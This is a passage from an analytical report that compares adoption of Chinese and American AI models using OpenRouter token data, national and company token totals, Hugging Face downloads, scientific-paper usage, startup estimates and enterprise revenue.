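The other explanations are mainly assertions. A City News Service column attributed low prices to cheap Chinese electricity and manufacturing, and put industrial power about 40 per cent below American prices. But power is a small part of the cost. A chip that draws 700 watts all year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours. At the column's price of 0.3 to 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $300 in China, which implies about $500 in America. The $200 difference is tiny compared with the price of a leading AI chip, which is tens of thousands of dollars. Cooling adds to both bills but doesn't change the conclusion, and Chinese power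 prices don't lower the cost of running a Chinese model on an American host.

Gordon's sources also credited cheaper domestic processors and American export controls, which forced Chinese laboratories to get more out of weaker chips. George Chen of the consultancy Asia Group said a company could buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia. That lowers the cost only if each local chip does more than a tenth of the work of an Nvidia chip, and Gordon gives no figure for this. Low profit margins may also contribute, but the gross margins in the UBS survey suggest that most Chinese developers were not selling below the cost of running the models.

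### Companies that moved work

Lindy is the clearest case of a complete switch. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said that moving to DeepSeek saved the company millions. An assistant app makes a very large number of fairly simple calls, so the price of each token strongly affects its costs.

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, moved only part of its work to Chinese models. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote in June that it had halved its AI spending by getting more employees to use Kimi and GLM. If these models cost a tenth as much per token as the ones they replaced, Coinbase would have had to move about 56 per cent of its tokens to save half. Chinese models would then process most of its tokens but account for only 11 per cent of its reduced AI spending.

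Andy Fang of DoorDash said that giving simpler work to Kimi produced better results at lower cost. The European studio kept Claude for the hardest fifth of its work. If that fifth used a fifth of the tokens, and Claude cost ten times as much per token as Kimi K2.5, the studio would still have paid Anthropic about 71 per cent of its bill.

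## How OpenRouter compares with other measures of AI adoption

OpenRouter carried about 1 per cent of the world's tokens in March 2026. Chinese developers also led in downloads of open-weight models, and took that lead half a year earlier than on OpenRouter. But American models still led among consumers outside China, in scientific research, and probably among large companies.

### OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens

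China's National Data Administration announced on 24 March that the country was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day. Zhu describes this as the average for the month so far in *China’s Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*. The figure was 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 0.1 trillion at the start of 2024, according to CnTechPost's *China's daily AI token usage surges past 140 trillion* (2026).

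OpenRouter processed 13.95 trillion tokens a week in mid-February, or about 2 trillion a day, which is 1.4 per cent of China's daily use. The two totals hardly overlap. If customers in China accounted for 6 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, as in the 2025 study, they used about 0.12 trillion a day there, less than a thousandth of national use.

Several companies published their own totals that spring. The table converts them to trillions of tokens a day.

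| Whose tokens | Published figure (2026) | Trillions a day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | over 140 trillion a day, March | 140 | use inside China |
| ByteDance | over 120 trillion a day, early April | 120 | Doubao models, mostly in China |
| Google, all | 3.2 quadrillion a month, May | about 105 | Google's own products and its customers |
| Google, API | over 16 billion a minute, first quarter | 23 | customers' direct API use |
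| OpenAI, API | over 15 billion a minute, March | 21.6 | excludes ChatGPT |
| Microsoft | over 300 customers heading for 1 trillion each this year | at least 0.8 | only those customers |
| OpenRouter | 20.4 trillion in the week to 22 March | 2.9 | public requests |

The ByteDance figure comes from *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens* (Cheng, 2026), and Fortune (2026) reported Google's monthly total. Google's chief executive gave the API figure, about a fifth of the company's total, in the *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). OpenAI (2026) published its API volume when it announced a funding round. Microsoft (2026) gave no total in its April earnings call, so its row is a minimum based on the largest customers of Foundry, its service for selling access to models.

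ByteDance's total is hard to reconcile with the national one. TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026) reports that Doubao's use had doubled in three months, which means it had grown by about 60 trillion tokens a day. National use grew by only 40 trillion over roughly the same period. The two totals probably differ in date and scope, because otherwise everyone else's use in China would have halved. Some of ByteDance's tokens also come from abroad, although CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reports that its use is mainly domestic.

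Yang identifies AI-generated video, rather than text, as the main source of Doubao's token volume and estimates that a single video can use tens of millions of tokens. At 10 million tokens, one video counts as much as 12,500 short chat questions. ByteDance credited both video and agents for the growth.

The published totals can be used to check the TBPN hosts' estimate that OpenRouter carries 1 to 2 per cent of the world's tokens. LatePost reported in March that Google and OpenAI had each passed 100 trillion tokens a day. Google's figure agrees with its May total. OpenAI would have to process nearly 80 trillion tokens a day outside the API to reach 100 trillion. That is about 87,000 for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or more than 100 short questions per person a day. Heavy use of the coding agent Codex could account for part of that, but LatePost's figure for OpenAI may be too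 high.

China, Google and OpenAI together therefore processed between 262 trillion tokens a day (counting only OpenAI's API) and 340 trillion (using LatePost's figure). OpenRouter's 2.9 trillion was 0.9 to 1.1 per cent of that. Its share of all tokens must have been lower, because the sum leaves out Anthropic, Meta and many others. If half of China's tokens were video, though, OpenRouter's share of the remaining tokens would be 1.1 to 1.5 per cent. The lower end of the hosts' estimate is reasonable, but 2 per cent is probably too high.

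OpenRouter had a larger share of the narrower market for API access. Its March traffic equalled 6.5 per cent of Google's and OpenAI's combined API traffic, though including Anthropic or the Chinese cloud companies in the comparison would lower that percentage.

The published totals do not show Chinese models ahead worldwide. Chinese models presumably processed nearly all of China's 140 trillion tokens, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell there. Google and OpenAI together processed between 122 and 200 trillion, almost all on American models, and other American companies would add to that total. The two countries may have been fairly close, and which one led could depend on whether video is included.

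OpenRouter's share has probably risen since the spring estimate. Its traffic grew 1.7-fold between early April and late June, not much faster than Doubao's, which reached 180 trillion tokens a day in June (TMTPost, *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion*, 2026). But by late November OpenRouter was processing 36 trillion tokens a day, more than five times its June rate. Unless the rest of the market grew as fast, the spring estimate is now too low.

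#### Anthropic's use outside OpenRouter

In September 2025, xAI's Grok Code Fast led OpenRouter's ranking by a wide margin. TBPN Digest's *Grok Code Fast dominates OpenRouter but the data flatters xAI* (2025) argued that the ranking missed most of Anthropic's business, because OpenRouter accounted for only 5 per cent of Anthropic's API revenue. The same objection applies when Chinese models lead the ranking.

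Anthropic had 12 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in the four weeks to 14 April 2026. If the 5 per cent figure still held then, and Anthropic's customers paid similar prices on and off the platform, its whole API processed 20 times its OpenRouter traffic, or about 2.4 times as many tokens as all the models on OpenRouter together. This is only a rough guide, because the 5 per cent figure comes from a summary of a talk show.

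### Downloads of open-weight models

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, is a much larger source of data on them than OpenRouter. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on the site. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. The Chinese total had passed the American one in late July 2025.

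Alibaba's Qwen accounts for most of that lead, with 942 million downloads, or 82 per cent of the Chinese total. All the other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, fewer than half as many as Meta's Llama models. Chinese models also took the lead on OpenRouter in February, but Qwen was not among the models that produced that crossover. Those models came from MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, which had only a small fraction of Qwen's downloads.

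Model size explains much of the difference. OpenRouter's customers mostly rent access to models far too large to run on a laptop, while about three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which people can run on modest hardware. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu combined.

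Lambert and Brand compare models of similar size by dividing a model's downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. A score above 1 puts a model among the leaders of its class. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 after 180 days. GLM-5 reached the same level after 30 days but fell to 7.4 by day 90, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 in its first week to 9.6 after 90 days. DeepSeek V3.2, third on OpenRouter in mid-March, stayed below 1. American open-weight models could thus be downloaded heavily while being nearly absent from the top of OpenRouter's list.

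Downloads are a poor measure of how much people use a model. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including requests from automated tests. A bank that downloads Qwen once and runs it for 10,000 employees adds one download, while a student's test program that fetches the same model every night adds 365 a year. The count also excludes downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, and from copies that cloud companies may keep.

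Counts by different organisations can also disagree widely. Pichai told investors in April that developers had downloaded Google's open models more than 500 million times. A month earlier, Lambert and Brand's data showed only about 247 million total downloads for all American models other than Llama combined. Google may have included sites or kinds of model that they left out. Using Google's figure would bring the American total to at least 976 million, which is still below China's, and a broader count would probably raise the Chinese total too.

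VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley's Lunch* (2025) quotes a Financial Times report on a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face that found a much narrower Chinese lead. Over the previous year, new Chinese models had 17 per cent of downloads and American models 15.8 per cent. Part of the difference is timing, because Lambert and Brand also found a small gap at first. It was 23 million downloads at the start of August 2025 and grew to 428 million by the following March.

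The models that developers build on are better evidence of serious interest, because training an open model further on one's own data takes some work. Chinese models were the basis for 70 per cent of the new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026, and Qwen alone accounted for 69 per cent. The count excludes derivatives that companies keep private.

Lambert and Brand also cite OpenRouter data as supporting evidence, but these data can't be used to check OpenRouter's own ranking independently. They do help explain the crossover. In January 2026, Chinese developers already had 72.7 per cent of the tokens used by the ten leading open-weight models on the platform. Since Chinese developers had largely displaced American open-weight models before February, their later gains had to come mainly from proprietary models or from new use.

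### Models in scientific papers

Scientific papers provide evidence about people who may never have used OpenRouter. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to exclude papers that only mentioned a model or whose authors had used one only to help with the writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 in which a model was used for the research itself.

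The most useful figures cover papers that used only one family of models, since a paper comparing ten models will usually include GPT and Qwen whatever the researchers prefer. OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9 per cent of single-family papers in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in the first half of 2026. Qwen reached 22 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for Llama, 6.2 for Google's Gemini, 4 for Claude and 3 for DeepSeek.

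Authors chose an open-weight family in 44 per cent of the papers, and Chinese developers supplied 60.5 per cent of those choices, so Chinese open-weight models had about 27 per cent of the total. The main American families were still well ahead among researchers, with about 65 per cent, although the gap had narrowed quickly.

Much of the Chinese growth came from institutions in China. The next table gives Dunivin's estimates for 2026, adjusted for differences between research fields. The proprietary share is what remains after subtracting the shares of the two open-weight groups.

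| Paper's first or last author | Chinese open-weight | Other open-weight | Proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Researchers without a link to China were twice as likely to choose a non-Chinese open-weight model as a Chinese one. This is evidence against the idea that developers everywhere were turning to Chinese models. Even at Chinese institutions, proprietary models were more common than Chinese open-weight ones, and most of those proprietary models were probably American.

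These estimates by institution are less reliable than the overall totals because the author data have large gaps. Dunivin could establish an author's country for only 39.5 per cent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. The open-weight share was 35.8 per cent among papers with known countries, compared with 44 per cent among all papers. The papers without a known country must therefore have used open-weight models more often, so the true Chinese shares may be higher in both rows.

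Publication is also slow, so a paper that appeared in March 2026 may describe experiments from the previous summer, before most of the models in the crossover existed. Kimi was the chosen family in only 19 of the 16,125 single-family papers from 2026. The study can't confirm or rule out a sudden change in February, but it shows a steady move towards Chinese models over several years, much of it within China.

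### The claim that 80 per cent of startups use Chinese models

The 80 per cent figure comes from a remark by Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, in The Economist in 2025. VC Cafe presented it as the share of startups pitching to a16z that used Chinese open models. Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* applied it to new AI startups in general.

Casado put the chance that a startup using an open-source model was using a Chinese one at about 80 per cent. He later clarified that only 20 to 30 per cent of the startups used open models. That implies 16 to 24 per cent used Chinese models, less than a third of the share reported in headlines.

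The corrected version is quite believable because it is close to Chinese developers' 72.7 per cent share among leading open-weight models on OpenRouter in January and their 70 per cent share of new derivatives on Hugging Face. But it is one investor's impression of the companies that approached his firm, and it counts a startup that uses Qwen for one minor feature the same as one that uses it for everything.

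Individual developers were also choosing Chinese models. TBPN Digest reported in February that David Heinemeier Hansson, founder of the software company 37signals, now usually used Kimi K2 to fix bugs. He is an experienced programmer who could afford Claude, so his choice is some evidence of Kimi K2's quality, though he is only one person.

Chinese models also gained a large share of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, but apparently not until May, and on a smaller scale than on OpenRouter. This somewhat supports the view that OpenRouter is an early indicator of adoption, at least among other developers.

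Vercel's data are less informative about companies that manage their own access to models. Asplund distinguishes marketplaces such as OpenRouter and public gateways such as Vercel's from gateways that companies run behind their own firewalls. OpenRouter and Vercel cannot count the traffic on these private gateways.

### Large companies and consumers

The evidence on large companies is indirect, but most of it favours American models. In April, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that 5,000 Foundry customers had used open-source models. Microsoft (2026) put the total number of Foundry customers at 100,000 in its July earnings call. If the total was similar in April, only about 5 per cent had used any open model, and some of those must have chosen an American or European one.

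This doesn't show the Chinese share of tokens, since a few of the 5,000 could be very heavy users. Foundry's customers may also be unusually loyal to OpenAI, Microsoft's long-standing partner. Still, the contrast with OpenRouter is large, as Chinese models had at least 30 per cent of American companies' tokens there every week from 8 February.

Much business use of AI happens outside OpenRouter. Pichai reported that 330 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the previous twelve months, and 35 of them had reached 10 trillion. Together, the 330 customers processed at least 645 trillion tokens. OpenRouter would have needed nearly eleven months to process that many at its mid-February rate. Pichai did not break these figures down by model, so Chinese models that Google hosts could have processed some of the tokens.

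The difference in revenue is greater still. OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month in March, more than 40 per cent of it from businesses. These customers therefore spent over $800 million a month, at least ten times what all OpenRouter's customers were spending by Sacra's estimate. MiniMax, whose model led OpenRouter in February, had revenue of $79 million in the whole of 2025, according to Gordon. OpenAI was earning that much in little more than a day. (MiniMax did earn 70 per cent of its revenue outside China, so its foreign demand was real.)

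ChatGPT was also far ahead among consumers outside China. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers, and said that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app. It also claimed that people spent four times as much time on ChatGPT as on the next largest app, and four times as much as on all other AI apps combined. Both claims can be true only if the second app accounts for nearly all the time spent on AI apps other than ChatGPT. OpenAI had an interest in impressing investors, but an error in these ratios would be unlikely to change which app led.

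Consumers in China mostly use Chinese apps, above all Doubao, which has 100 million daily users. That figure isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count. Among cloud companies, ByteDance's Volcano Engine handled 49.2 per cent of China's token processing in the first half of 2025, ahead of Alibaba and Baidu, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025).

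Download counts and OpenRouter rankings, the measures that journalists cite most often for China's success abroad, don't capture the country's most used model, ByteDance's Doubao. Doubao contributes little to the download counts because ByteDance has kept most of its models proprietary. It also wasn't among the Chinese models that led OpenRouter in February and March. Yet LatePost's growth rate implies that Doubao was already processing about 60 trillion tokens a day in early February, roughly 30 times as many as all of OpenRouter.

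### Chinese models inside other products

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which shows how hard it can be to assign a model to one country. A Cursor co-founder called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi at the launch. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor continued the model's training on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning to train it to work as an agent.

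Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that the Chinese base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). But computing power is a poor guide to how much the base contributed, because without it Cursor would have had to train a model from scratch.

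Moonshot said in a statement that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership (Willison, 2026). The arrangement therefore combined a Chinese base model with further American training and an American host, and Moonshot may have earned money from it. The tokens programmers use with Composer 2 in Cursor don't count towards Kimi's total on OpenRouter. If Cursor had sold the model on OpenRouter under its own name, the press would have counted those tokens as American.

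Cursor built its next version, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint and released it in May, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*. This makes it less likely that Cursor's first use of Kimi was a brief experiment. Meta, a much larger company, may have done something similar, since Gordon reports that it trained its Muse Spark model partly with Qwen.

Companies that run models on their own machines are equally hard to count. Yang describes rapid growth in private systems at Chinese insurers, manufacturers and government bodies, helped by open licences, smaller models and better support for Huawei's chips. Most of these systems presumably use Chinese models. This report has no comparable account of companies elsewhere, so uncounted use clearly adds to the total for Chinese models inside China, but its effect on their share abroad is uncertain.

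### Leaders by part of the market

The table gives the most likely leader in each part of the market in the first half of 2026. The leader among startups is the hardest to identify. Casado's corrected estimate implies that most startups were not using Chinese models in late 2025, but by July Chinese models accounted for more than half of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter. Those companies may have bought most of their access to American models elsewhere.

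| Part of the market | Who led | Main evidence | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers outside China | American models, by far | ChatGPT's users and visits | Good on the leader, though the figures are OpenAI's own |
| Large companies outside China | Probably American models | Foundry customers, OpenAI's business revenue | Weak, with no direct split by country |
| Startups and independent developers | Chinese among open-weight models, unclear overall | OpenRouter, Vercel, Hugging Face, Casado's estimate | Good for open-weight models, weak for the rest |
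| Researchers | American models, with Qwen gaining | Dunivin's study of papers | Good but slow to reflect new models |
| Users inside China | Chinese models, with ByteDance first | Official total, Doubao's volume, IDC | Good on the leader, poor on exact volumes |
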